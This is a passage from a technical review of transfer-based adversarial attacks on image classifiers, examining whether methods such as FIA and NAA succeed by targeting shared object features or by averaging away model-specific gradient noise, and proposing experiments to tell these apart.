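At a budget of 8, FIA and NAA keep a solid lead over the other methods on Inception-v3. On ViT, FIA's lead over MI-FGSM drops from 30 points at the larger budget to 9, and its lead over DI drops from 25 to under 6. ViT misclassifies 5.3% of the clean images, so FIA's remaining effect is small. Much of the transfer from a ResNet-50 to ViT in this evaluation therefore depends on the larger budget. NAA also overtakes FIA on both Inception-v3 and ViT, although FIA stays ahead on the other two convolutional networks.

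## Whether the weights mark object features that models share

Wang and colleagues explain FIA's transfer by what its weights pick out. In their account, the aggregate gradient highlights features of the labelled object, different networks base their decisions on those same features, and disrupting them therefore fools networks that the attacker has never seen. Zhang and colleagues explain NAA in much the same way. The explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

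| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Location: the weights fall on the object | More of the weight lies inside the object's outline than its area alone would predict |
| Agreement: different models rely on the same object features | Weight maps from separately trained networks match on the same image |
| Cause: suppressing those features makes the images transfer | Transfer drops when the attacker moves the weights off those features and changes nothing else |

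One claim can be true without the others. For example, the weights could fall on a dog while one network relies on its ears and another on its fur. Or the weights could mark features that every network uses, while the attack transfers mainly because averaging removes noise. The FIA and NAA papers support the explanation with success rates and pictures, but report none of the measurements in the table.

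### Pictures of gradients and attention

Wang and colleagues show the gradient at layer conv3_3 of VGG-16 for a few images, before and after averaging over masked copies. The averaged gradient is cleaner and more concentrated on the object. This is some evidence that the weights mark the object's location, but averaging makes any map look cleaner, including one concentrated on the water behind a boat. The layer also has 256 channels, which a single picture has to combine or select from, so two weight maps could produce the same picture and still push the neurons at each position in opposite directions.

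The main illustration in the NAA paper shows the attention of the surrogate and a target model on a photograph of a mouse beside a lake, before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NAA finds the important features on the mouse and not on the lake. But the illustration only shows where the networks' evidence for the label lies, which doesn't establish where NAA's weights lie. They cite earlier feature attacks to support the claim that models agree on which features are important, and don't measure that agreement themselves.

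The FIA paper's supplementary material has many more pictures. Wang and colleagues used four surrogates to attack randomly chosen test images, then drew Grad-CAM maps for the correct label on seven normally trained and five adversarially trained models. Under the older attacks, attention moves off the object on the surrogate but is still on it on the other models. Under FIA, attention is off the object on most of the other models too.

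### Attention moves when an attack succeeds

These maps seem to depend on whether an attack succeeded rather than how it worked, so they may not show that FIA causes misclassification by suppressing the object's features. The older attacks also move attention off the object on the surrogate, where they nearly always succeed, and one of them, MI-FGSM, uses no feature weights.

For many networks, part of this effect follows from the definition of Grad-CAM. ResNet and Inception models end by averaging each channel over all positions and adding up the averages with one weight per channel. Let $A_c(p)$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$ in the last convolutional layer, $P$ the number of positions, $v_c$ the channel's weight for the correct label, and $b$ a constant. The correct label's logit is

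$$l(x,y)=b+\frac1P\sum_p\sum_c v_c\,A_c(p).$$

Its gradient with respect to $A_c(p)$ is $v_c/P$ at every position, and Grad-CAM uses this as the channel's weight. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the map and its total are

$$H(p)=\frac1P\sum_c v_c\,A_c(p),\qquad \sum_p H(p)=l(x,y)-b .$$

Any attack that lowers the logit lowers the map's total by the same amount. Suppose that, on the clean image, the object contributes 9 to the total and the background contributes 1. If an attack lowers the total to 2, at least 7 of the 8 lost must come from the object, unless the background's contribution turns negative. The map would therefore show less attention on the object even if the attacker had never tried to locate it.

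An attack can also succeed by raising another label's logit, which may leave the map for the correct label unchanged. The maps in the supplement suggest that FIA usually removes evidence for the correct label in the target models. To test whether it disrupts object features in particular, one could compare FIA and MI-FGSM images that lower a target model's logit for the correct label by the same amount. If it does, positions on the object should account for more of the reduction with FIA than with MI-FGSM.

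### Measuring location and agreement

Location is easy to measure. Let $w_c(p)$ be the weight of the neuron in channel $c$ at position $p$, and let $O$ be the set of positions inside the object's outline. The object's share of the weight is

$$\frac{\sum_{p\in O}\sum_c |w_c(p)|}{\sum_{p}\sum_c |w_c(p)|}.$$

If the object covers 40% of the image, finding 42% of the weight on it would mean little, but finding 80% would be strong evidence. ImageNet has bounding boxes for many of its photographs, so this would be easy to measure. The same calculation on raw gradients would show whether averaging moves weight onto the object or only smooths the map. Multiplying each weight by the change in activation that the attack achieves would also help, because a large weight contributes almost nothing to the loss if the neuron's activation barely changes.

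Agreement between models is harder to measure because the neurons of two networks don't correspond. Channel 17 of a VGG-16 layer has no counterpart in Inception-v3. One can instead sum the absolute weights over channels, resize the resulting maps to the same grid and correlate them. Some correlation will appear regardless, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a fair comparison would subtract the correlation between one network's map for an image and the other network's map for a different image. Even then, the result would show only that the networks use the same places, since both could use a dog's head, one for the texture of the fur and the other for the outline of the ears.

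#### Covering the surrogate's attention area

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM to compare the attention areas of different models. They found that the areas of convolutional networks overlap a good deal with one another but much less with those of transformers. They then replaced growing parts of a ResNet-18's attention area with random noise in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy dropped by up to 30% on other convolutional networks and by less than 10% on transformers.

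This is better evidence than a map drawn after an attack, because Zou and colleagues changed the image and measured the effect. It suggests that convolutional networks rely on many of the same regions. The result for transformers could mean that they rely on different regions, or that they cope better with missing patches wherever the patches are. Covering equally large areas chosen at random, or from a transformer's own attention map, would distinguish between these explanations.

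If shared regions explain FIA's transfer, its advantage over MI-FGSM should be much smaller against transformers. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the advantage was nearly as large on ViT as on Inception-v3 at a budget of 16, but only about half as large at a budget of 8. The result at 8 fits the prediction better.

### What attribution tests can establish

A plausible-looking map is weak evidence that an attribution method reflects what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this for saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that matter to a prediction. Some of these maps resemble the output of a plain edge detector, which uses no trained network or training data.

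"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the saliency map changes. The second trains a network on randomly permuted labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give different maps in both tests.

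Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values.

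These findings partly apply to hidden-layer weights. FIA's weights are averaged gradients, and both plain gradients and SmoothGrad's averaged gradients changed substantially in the test with permuted labels, so FIA's weights probably depend on what the network has learned. The outline that persists in integrated gradients is less of a concern for NAA, because Adebayo and colleagues trace it to the multiplication by the input, and NAA's weights leave out the corresponding factor, the change in activation.

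The scrambled signs matter more for an attack, because a weight's sign decides whether the attack lowers or raises that neuron. A map of absolute weights could still highlight the object while the attack pushed the neurons there in random directions. One could check this by randomizing only the layers after $k$, which leaves the feature map unchanged, and recomputing FIA's weights. If the new map still concentrated on the object, that concentration would come from the image, the earlier layers or the architecture, not from what the later layers had learned about the label.

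Passing these tests wouldn't show that models agree, however. A gradient that reflected only one network's peculiarities would change completely if that network were randomized, so it would pass easily. To mark shared features, the weights must change under randomization and stay similar when a new network is trained from scratch.

#### Images in which the right answer is known

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of the randomization test depend on the data. It uses tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. For example, one network learns to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass this modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* also points out that the correct saliency map is generally unknown.

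Tasks of this kind would be a good way to test the location claim. If the digit alone determines the label, weight on the shape is a mistake, and nobody has to judge by eye what the network should use. One could train two surrogates on the same images with different labelling rules and see whether FIA's weights move from one object to the other.

#### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test, remove-and-retrain, in 2019. The researcher deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures how far accuracy drops. Without retraining, accuracy could drop because the damaged images look unlike anything in the training set. The baseline is the drop in accuracy when the same number of random pixels is deleted instead.

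A version for FIA would delete the highest-ranked neurons at layer $k$ and retrain the layers after it. But if two channels carry the same information, deleting one won't reduce a retrained network's performance, since it can learn to use the other. The target of an attack isn't retrained, so a neuron could fail the test and still be worth attacking.

A researcher could extend the test to measure agreement between models by ranking the pixels with one architecture, deleting the highest-ranked ones, and training a different architecture on the damaged images. If accuracy dropped more than after random deletion, the deleted pixels would have contained information that the second network also needed.

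### Changing the weights and nothing else

The causal claim needs attacks with altered weights. FIA's ablation goes part of the way, because it compares averaged gradients with raw ones, but averaging changes the weights' positions, signs and relative sizes all at once. Shuffling the weights would separate these. Each of the following controls keeps some properties of FIA's weight map and destroys others:

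| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle positions within each channel | The weights that each channel contains | Location |
| Shuffle channels at each position | The total weight at each position | Which feature the attack suppresses |
| Choose every sign at random | Location and size | Whether the attack suppresses or strengthens a feature |
| Use the weights from another image | The general pattern of the network | Everything specific to this image |

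If shuffling the weights across positions barely reduced FIA's transferability, their location could hardly explain its success. If weights from another image worked just as well, it would be doubtful that FIA succeeds by finding the important features of the image it attacks.

The optimizer may make location matter less than the pictures suggest. MI-FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of its accumulated gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. A neuron in layer conv3_3 of VGG-16 responds to a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, so many background pixels don't affect any neuron over the object. If averaging reduces all background weights to a tenth of their size, the gradients at those pixels also shrink to a tenth but keep their signs, so the first step doesn't change there. Later steps may differ a little, because MI-FGSM divides each gradient by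 its norm over the whole image.

A weight map with large weights on the object and small ones elsewhere therefore doesn't confine the perturbation to the object. The relative sizes of the weights matter only where a pixel affects several neurons whose contributions to its gradient have opposite signs. Setting the background weights to exactly zero does leave pixels far from the object unchanged. An attacker could run FIA once with zero weights outside the object and once with zero weights inside it. For a fair comparison, both runs should be able to change about the same number of pixels.

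### Shared features that people don't recognize

Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including noise too faint for people to see. They say it therefore learns both the object's features and "noisy" features specific to the model. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) for the idea that classifiers use such signals.

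Ilyas and colleagues argue that the noisy features are predictive, although people don't recognize them, and that different models learn them. This makes it harder to believe that the features are specific to one model. A faint pattern that helps predict the label is a property of the photographs, so two networks trained on the same photographs can both learn it. FIA's weights could then mark features that models share, even if a person would call none of them part of the object.

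FIA's masks degrade fine texture everywhere, so FIA might give low weights to some fine features that other networks also use. RPA's patches spare some of that texture, and RPA transfers better. This could be because networks share some fine texture features, but it could equally be because of the other differences between the two attacks.

A faint pattern may still belong to the object. The fine grain of an animal's fur, for example, is part of the animal even if nobody notices it. But counting such patterns changes the claim, because "object feature" would then mean any signal located on the object. The evidence would have to show that a feature lies within the object's outline, rather than that it looks meaningful.

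### Gains from outside the attention area

Zou and colleagues based their attack, NAMEA, on the idea that image regions outside one network's attention area may matter to another network. Its four surrogates are two small transformers, a ResNet-18 and an Inception-v3. At each step, NAMEA combines two gradients of the classification loss. The first is computed on the unmasked adversarial image, as in an ordinary attack. For the second, NAMEA covers the surrogate's attention area with random noise, computes the gradient on the masked image, and uses it only for pixels outside that area.

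Zou and colleagues tested NAMEA, with a perturbation budget of 8, on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. Removing the gradient from outside the attention area lowered the average success rate by 9.2%, and removing the ordinary gradient lowered it by 7.4%. If transfer depended mostly on the features that a surrogate relies on most, one would expect removing the ordinary gradient to lower the rate far more.

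Removing either gradient also halves the number of gradients behind each step, so some loss was likely anyway. Zou and colleagues addressed this by keeping the second gradient and changing the region it came from. The area outside attention did better than the attention area or random patches of 56 by 56 pixels. It also did better than randomly shuffling and rotating blocks of the image, with the same number of copies. But these variants also added the second gradient at every pixel, whereas NAMEA adds it only outside the attention area, which Zou and colleagues say protects the gradient inside that area from interference. Because the comparison changes both the region and how the gradients combine, it can't show how much the region contributes.

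A stronger defence of object features is that pixels outside the attention area can still belong to the object. The attention area includes only pixels whose value on one surrogate's Grad-CAM map is at least 0.6. In a photograph of a dog, it might include the head and leave out most of the body. With the head covered, the gradient for the correct label would target the remaining evidence, much of which could be the body. The results for other thresholds fit this reading. A lower threshold covers more of the image and reduces the success rate, and Zou and colleagues suggest that it removes meaningful features from the remaining area.

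This reply preserves the claim that models rely on the object but weakens the claim that they share its features. If a convolutional network relies on a dog's head and a transformer on its body, they use different features of the same object. An attacker who uses the convolutional network as the surrogate and gives its strongest features the largest weights, as FIA does, would then put too little weight on the features that matter to the transformer. Outlining the objects would make it possible to measure how much of NAMEA's second gradient falls on them.

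### Texture in the background

Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, propose an attack that deliberately favours the background. Season blurs the surrogate's gradient to obtain a coarse part and treats the remainder as fine texture. It reduces the fine part over most of the image but keeps it at full strength in regions it identifies as background. Wang, Gao and Xu reason that convolutional networks are sensitive to texture anywhere, while transformers rely more on the object's shape. Season also removes any overlap between the accumulated fine and coarse perturbations.

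"Background" here means the 15% of pixels where the clean image's gradient is smallest. These pixels could just as well lie on a smooth part of the object. The other 85% keep a weight of 0.7, so Season can weaken fine texture on the object only moderately.

By the printed equations, the mask should do almost nothing. Let $W$ be the array of weights (1 or 0.7), $g_s^H$ the fine part of the gradient at step $s$, and $\mu$ the momentum factor. The direction of the fine perturbation at step $t$ is

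$$\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{s\le t}\mu^{t-s}\,W\odot g_s^H\right)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{s\le t}\mu^{t-s}\,g_s^H\right).$$

The two sides are equal because $W$ is positive and doesn't change between steps. If the mask changes a pixel's momentum from −0.2 to −0.14, the pixel still moves by the same amount in the same direction. Season also normalizes the gradient at each step, which could slightly change how much each step counts but can't direct the texture towards the background.

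The reported gains from the mask are correspondingly small. In an ablation on 1,024 images with a ResNet-50 surrogate, these were the success rates in percent:

| Version | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.5 | 29.9 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| MI-FGSM with mask | 89.7 | 31.0 | 40.9 | 53.8 |
| Coarse and fine parts | 89.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| Coarse and fine parts, with mask | 91.8 | 34.8 | 42.4 | 56.4 |
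| Overlap removed, no mask | 91.4 | 36.1 | 41.6 | 56.4 |
| Overlap removed, with mask | 93.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 56.8 |

The mask raises the success rate by 0.4 to 1.6 points on average, but in the complete attack it lowers the rate on ViT-B/16. No control uses a random mask or one that favours the object. If the code follows the equations, either of those masks should produce about the same small changes. Season's results therefore give little reason to think that background texture is a good target.

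Season's frequency results are more relevant to what models share. Wang, Gao and Xu measured the ratio of fine-detail energy to coarse-structure energy in the loss gradient and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. Treating the coarse and fine parts separately, with no mask, raised the success rate on ViT-B/16 by four points and left ResNet-101 almost unchanged. Both results suggest that a transformer shares more of the ResNet's coarse features than of its fine ones. The coarse features may well include the object's shape, but the blur covers the whole image, so they could also include the background.

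## Whether averaging works by removing model-specific noise

The second explanation of these attacks is that averaging removes noise specific to the surrogate model. The gradient at a single image contains fluctuations specific to the network that produced it. Averaging over altered copies of the image cancels some of them and makes the attack direction more stable. This direction transfers because it fits the surrogate less closely. If this is right, FIA works for much the same reason as momentum, and its weights needn't identify object features.

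The two explanations overlap, because whatever remains after averaging removes the noise must also affect the target model. They differ on whether knowing which neurons matter helps, or whether any reasonable attack direction would transfer equally well after enough averaging.

### How much noise an average can remove

Consider the gradient with respect to one pixel, since pixels correspond across networks and neurons don't. On copy $i$ of the image, split the surrogate's gradient into three parts:

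$$g_i=s+u+e_i .$$

Here $s$ is the part that other networks share, $u$ is specific to the surrogate and appears in every copy, and $e_i$ is a fluctuation that changes from copy to copy. The clean image's gradient also contains a fluctuation, because the clean image is just another point on an uneven surface.

Let $u$ and $e_i$ together have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of it that comes from $u$. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between the noise in any two copies. The sum of $N$ gradients has $N$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

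$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

More copies shrink the second term but not the first. With $\sigma=1.4$, roughly the spread of the unstable neuron in the four-copy example, the standard deviations are as follows:

| Copies | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.44 |

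At 30 copies, a correlation of only $\rho=0.1$ nearly doubles the remaining noise. This matters because the optimizer uses the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose the shared part is 0.5 and the noise is normally distributed. One gradient has the wrong sign 36% of the time. Averaging 30 copies reduces that to 2.5% if $\rho=0$, but only to 16% if $\rho=0.1$. With $\rho=0.1$, the error rate would not fall below 13% however many copies were averaged.

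The same formula applies to each neuron's weight, and it fits the finding that FIA's gains level off at 30 to 40 copies. This leveling off doesn't prove that the copies are correlated, because it would also happen with $\rho=0$ once few wrong signs were left to correct.

The formula also shows why stable weights are weak evidence that models agree. If an attacker computed two averages from separate sets of 300 masks, the averages would typically differ by about 0.11. With $\rho=0.1$, both would still be off by about 0.44 in the same direction. The attacker would need a second network to detect $u$, because it is identical in the two averages and cancels when they are compared.

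### Comparing gradients across networks

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a measure of agreement between networks. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image and $g$ the target's. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to $\epsilon$, the best perturbation on the surrogate is $\epsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. It raises the target's loss by

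$$\Delta\ell=\epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R,\qquad R=\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The gradient alignment $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attack does more damage if the target is sensitive or if the two gradients point the same way. The expression changes a little for sign-based attacks, but the idea is the same.

The variability of the loss is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different data samples. It is closer to the variance of $u$ than to the variance across masks, although it concerns the loss, not the gradient. FIA uses one trained network, so it can't measure variance across retrained surrogates.

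Demontis and colleagues tested these measures on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines and on detectors of Android malware. They trained a strongly regularized and a weakly regularized model with each learning algorithm. The strongly regularized surrogates had less variable losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better. Alignment also correlated with how well a transferred attack did compared with a direct attack on the same target.

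These results support the idea that an unstable surrogate hurts transfer, but the neural networks had only two hidden layers and the tasks only two classes. In poisoning attacks, where the attacker corrupts the training data, alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients mattered more than low variability, and high variability even helped some surrogates. Stability thus seems to help only to the extent that it improves this alignment.

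### Averaging without weighting neurons

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the noise explanation three years before FIA. Their variance-reduced attack has no hidden layer to choose and no neuron weights. At each step it adds Gaussian noise $\xi_i$ to $m$ copies of the current image, averages the gradients of the ordinary classification loss, and takes a sign step:

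$$G_t=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla J(x_t^{adv}+\xi_i),\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_t)\right\}.$$

SmoothGrad, a 2017 method for making saliency maps less noisy, uses the same averaging operation. Averaging can therefore produce both a cleaner map and better transfer.

Wu and colleagues also measured agreement with the target directly, by computing the cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The cosine rose steadily with the number of noisy copies in both pairs of networks they tested, VGG-13 with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 with VGG-13. This is better evidence than stability under masking because it involves a second network.

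They then split one image's raw ResNet-34 gradient into a part along the averaged direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small step along either one changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small step along the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. For this image, at least, the remainder acted like model-specific noise.

The comparison of success rates is fairer than most in this literature because each attack computed 100 gradients per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps with one gradient each, and the variance-reduced attack took five steps with 20 each. At a perturbation budget of 15, the success rates in percent included these:

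| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary | Variance-reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 42.9 | 72.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2 | 82.2 |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1 | 49.2 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Running the ordinary attack for 100 steps probably didn't worsen its results by making it overfit. In a separate run with five steps, it reached only 58.7% from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 and 15.9% in the other direction.

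Wu and colleagues' ablations resemble FIA's. More copies helped at every budget they tried, and the best noise strength was about 15 on the 0 to 255 scale for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Weaker noise smooths too little, and stronger noise moves the average away from the gradient the attacker wants. FIA's success rate also depends on the number of copies, and it needs a moderate drop probability. Since an attack with no neuron weights behaves the same way, FIA's ablations don't show that attribution matters.

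Averaging didn't help every surrogate. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of a one-step attack from ResNet-20 to DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. With LeNet, a much weaker classifier, as the surrogate, the success rate on DenseNet rose only from 28.7% to 29.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary is too different from those of the accurate models. If so, most of LeNet's error would be in $u$, which averaging can't remove.

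The table also shows that transfer is asymmetric. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between two networks can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. A count of shared features can't explain it either, for the same reason. Noise might explain it if VGG-13's gradients were noisier than DenseNet-121's, but averaging narrowed the gap between the two directions only from 38 points to 33. Some of the remaining gap could arise because the two targets differ in sensitivity.

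#### Where FIA averages

FIA and the variance-reduced attack average different things. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gradient of the correct label's logit at the hidden layer on copy $i$, and $D_{k,i}$ the feature derivatives $D_k$ for that copy. If both attacks targeted this logit, their directions would be, up to sign,

$$\frac1N\sum_i D_{k,i}^{\top}\Delta_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_k(x_t^{adv})^{\top}\,\frac1N\sum_i\Delta_i .$$

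The first expression averages the whole product, as the variance-reduced attack does. The second averages only the part after the layer, as FIA does, so it does not reduce any noise in the earlier derivatives.

If smoothing were all that mattered, averaging the whole product should work at least as well. Evidence from VIM, a related attack, suggests otherwise, because VIM did worse than FIA in the FMAA paper's tests. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), which describes VIM, likens transfer to the way a trained model generalizes to new data, and borrows its correction from methods that reduce gradient noise in training. But VIM also uses a different loss and a different kind of noise, so the result doesn't show that FIA averages in a better place.

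### Noise inside the network

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) add the noise to a hidden layer instead of the image. Their attack, FAUG, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the feature map at each step and computes the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy. It uses one draw per step and no neuron weights, so ten steps need only ten gradients. The only averaging comes from MI-FGSM's momentum, which adds up gradients from different draws.

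FAUG raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on unseen models from 52.4% to 60.0% over eight surrogates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more varied gradients, which reduce overfitting. If FAUG and variance tuning remove much of the same noise, FAUG should add less to an attack that already averages over neighbouring images. The table shows the average success rates for four of the surrogates, with VMI-FGSM as the variance-tuned attack:

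| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with FAUG | VMI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM with FAUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| VGG-19 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| PiT-B | 57.7 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Swin-B | 43.3 | 54.2 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Across all eight surrogates, FAUG added 7.6 points to MI-FGSM and 2.6 points to VMI-FGSM. The gain was smaller with VMI-FGSM for every surrogate except PiT-B. One would expect this if the two kinds of noise have mostly the same effect, though some of the difference may arise because a stronger attack is harder to improve.

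The ablations are harder to reconcile with a general benefit from noise. With ResNet-50, noise at the first convolution gave 61.9%, while noise at the pooling layer gave 46.6%, well below MI-FGSM without any noise. With Visformer, the rate ranged from 37.0% to 74.2% depending on the layer. Activations have different scales in different layers, so the same noise may have been far too strong in some of them. (The paper gives a noise level of 3.0 for this test, but its best ResNet-50 result is identical to one at 0.3, so 3.0 may be a misprint.)

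The kind of noise also mattered. On ResNet-50, Gaussian noise reached 61.9%, uniform noise 61.2%, and dropout, which sets random activations to zero, 56.2%. FIA had the opposite result on pixels, where random deletion beat Gaussian noise by 18 points. Neither comparison matched the noise strengths carefully, but together they give no reason to think one kind is best everywhere.

### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

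Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a broader theory that covers both FIA and the variance-reduced attack. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, they argue that all twelve methods reduce interactions between parts of the perturbation.

Divide the perturbation into regions, and let $v(S)$ be the increase in the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in the set $S$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is

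$$I_{ab}=\mathbb{E}_S\left\{\left[v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})\right]-\left[v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)\right]\right\},$$

where the average runs over sets of the other regions. It measures how much more $a$ contributes when $b$ is present. If each region alone raises the loss by 1 and the two together raise it by 5, their interaction with no other regions present is 3.

The connection with smoothing comes from a second-order approximation of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the interactions add up to

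$$\sum_{a,b}I_{ab}=\delta^{\top}H\,\delta ,$$

counting each region's interaction with itself. This is the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. An attack with small interactions gains its loss from a steady slope and relies less on curvature that another network may not share.

Taking many small steps favours directions of high curvature. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified model, a many-step attack of total strength $\beta$ multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $(e^{\beta\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, while a single-step attack multiplies it by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=3$, the factor is 6.4 for many steps and 1 for a single step.

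They also found a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer on 50 ImageNet images, using perturbations of equal length from ResNets and DenseNets. That correlation could have other causes, but they also changed the interactions directly. Adding a penalty on interactions to PGD raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 36.5% to 63.7%, with DenseNet-201 as the source model. They scored each attack on its best perturbation over 100 steps, so running too long didn't lower the baseline's score.

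#### What the proof leaves open

The proofs omit the sign and clipping operations, which strongly affect FIA's perturbations. They also assume that the perturbation hardly changes which units are active.

The argument for FIA is less direct than the others. Zhang and colleagues divide interactions into low orders, which involve few other regions, and high orders, which involve many. They argue that masking destroys mainly high-order interactions and that these make up most of the total, so FIA's perturbations should usually have smaller interactions. But under an exactly quadratic loss, two regions interact equally strongly regardless of which other regions are present. The argument therefore seems to depend on the terms beyond second order that the quadratic approximation drops.

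Small interactions can't be sufficient for transfer either, because a zero perturbation has no interactions and fools no model. Larger interactions also don't always mean worse transfer. According to Zhang and colleagues' theory, multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step ones, and they cite earlier work in which multi-step attacks transferred worse. But Wu and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transferred better for most of their model pairs. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-101, for example, the one-step attack succeeded 34.4% of the time and the five-step attack 50.7%.

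Even if all twelve methods reduce interactions, the proofs compare each with a basic attack, not with the other methods. They don't show how much of FIA's gain comes from this reduction or why another way of weighting neurons might do better.

Smoothness and agreement between models also tend to change together. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) trains the surrogate further to agree with another model. This improved transfer and flattened the loss surface around clean, noisy and attacked images. The flatness may be what improves transfer, or it may be a by-product of learning what the other model responds to.

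### What smoothing leaves unexplained

RPA's patches and FIA's single-pixel masks both produce varied copies, yet their results differ. Noise removal could explain the difference if changing the masks moves variance from $u$ to $e_i$, which lowers $\rho$. But this explanation could fit any ranking of masks after the fact. One test is to average the same number of gradients under each type of mask and measure each average's cosine with a target's gradient. If patches help by removing more noise, their average should align better with the target's gradient.

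FIA's ablation showed that signed weights from averaged gradients beat both raw gradients and plain distance. This result is compatible with the noise explanation, because averaging can correct wrong signs, as in the pixel example. But averaging can't make up for a loss such as NRDM's, which has no sign to correct.

Maximising cross-entropy lowers the correct label's logit and raises the other labels' logits in proportion to their probabilities. For the photograph with logits of 10 for boat, 7 for dock and 1 for teapot, more than 99% of that upward push goes to dock. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this hurts transfer because another network may rank a different label second. FIA uses only the correct label's logit, so its weights don't push towards any particular rival label.

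Some of FIA's lead over MI-FGSM may therefore come from the logit rather than from averaging or object features. The logit can't explain the whole lead, since the raw-gradient version in FIA's ablation used the same logit and did much worse.

### Crossing the weights with the averaging

A factorial experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the weights and the amount of averaging independently. It would use three weight maps:

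- real weights, computed by FIA from 30 masked copies;
- shuffled weights, which are the same numbers assigned to neurons at random;
- uniform weights, which keep each neuron's sign but give all neurons the same size.

The attacker would run the attack twice with each map. At each step, one run would average the pixel gradient of the weighted loss over a few noisy copies, and the other would average it over many. The extra averaging has to happen at these steps because, if it happened only in the weight map, shuffling would undo it and both explanations would predict failure.

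In their strongest forms, the explanations predict these results:

| Weights | If the weights find important features | If averaging does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Real | High success with few or many copies | Success rises with the number of copies |
| Shuffled | Low success with few or many copies | Success rises about as much as with real weights |
| Uniform | Lower success than real weights | About the same success as real weights |

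Under a more moderate version of the noise explanation, shuffled weights would still fail, because averaging can't recover a direction that shuffling has destroyed. So the experiment should also include the plain logit of the correct label, averaged over the same copies. If the averaged logit matched FIA, the hidden-layer weights would be unnecessary. If averaging helped the real weights much more than the shuffled ones, both explanations would be partly right, since averaging would be removing noise from a direction that the weights had already made useful.

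One more pair of runs would show what FIA's own averaging contributes. The first would compute the weights from a single masked copy and the second from 30, and both would use the same small number of copies at each step.

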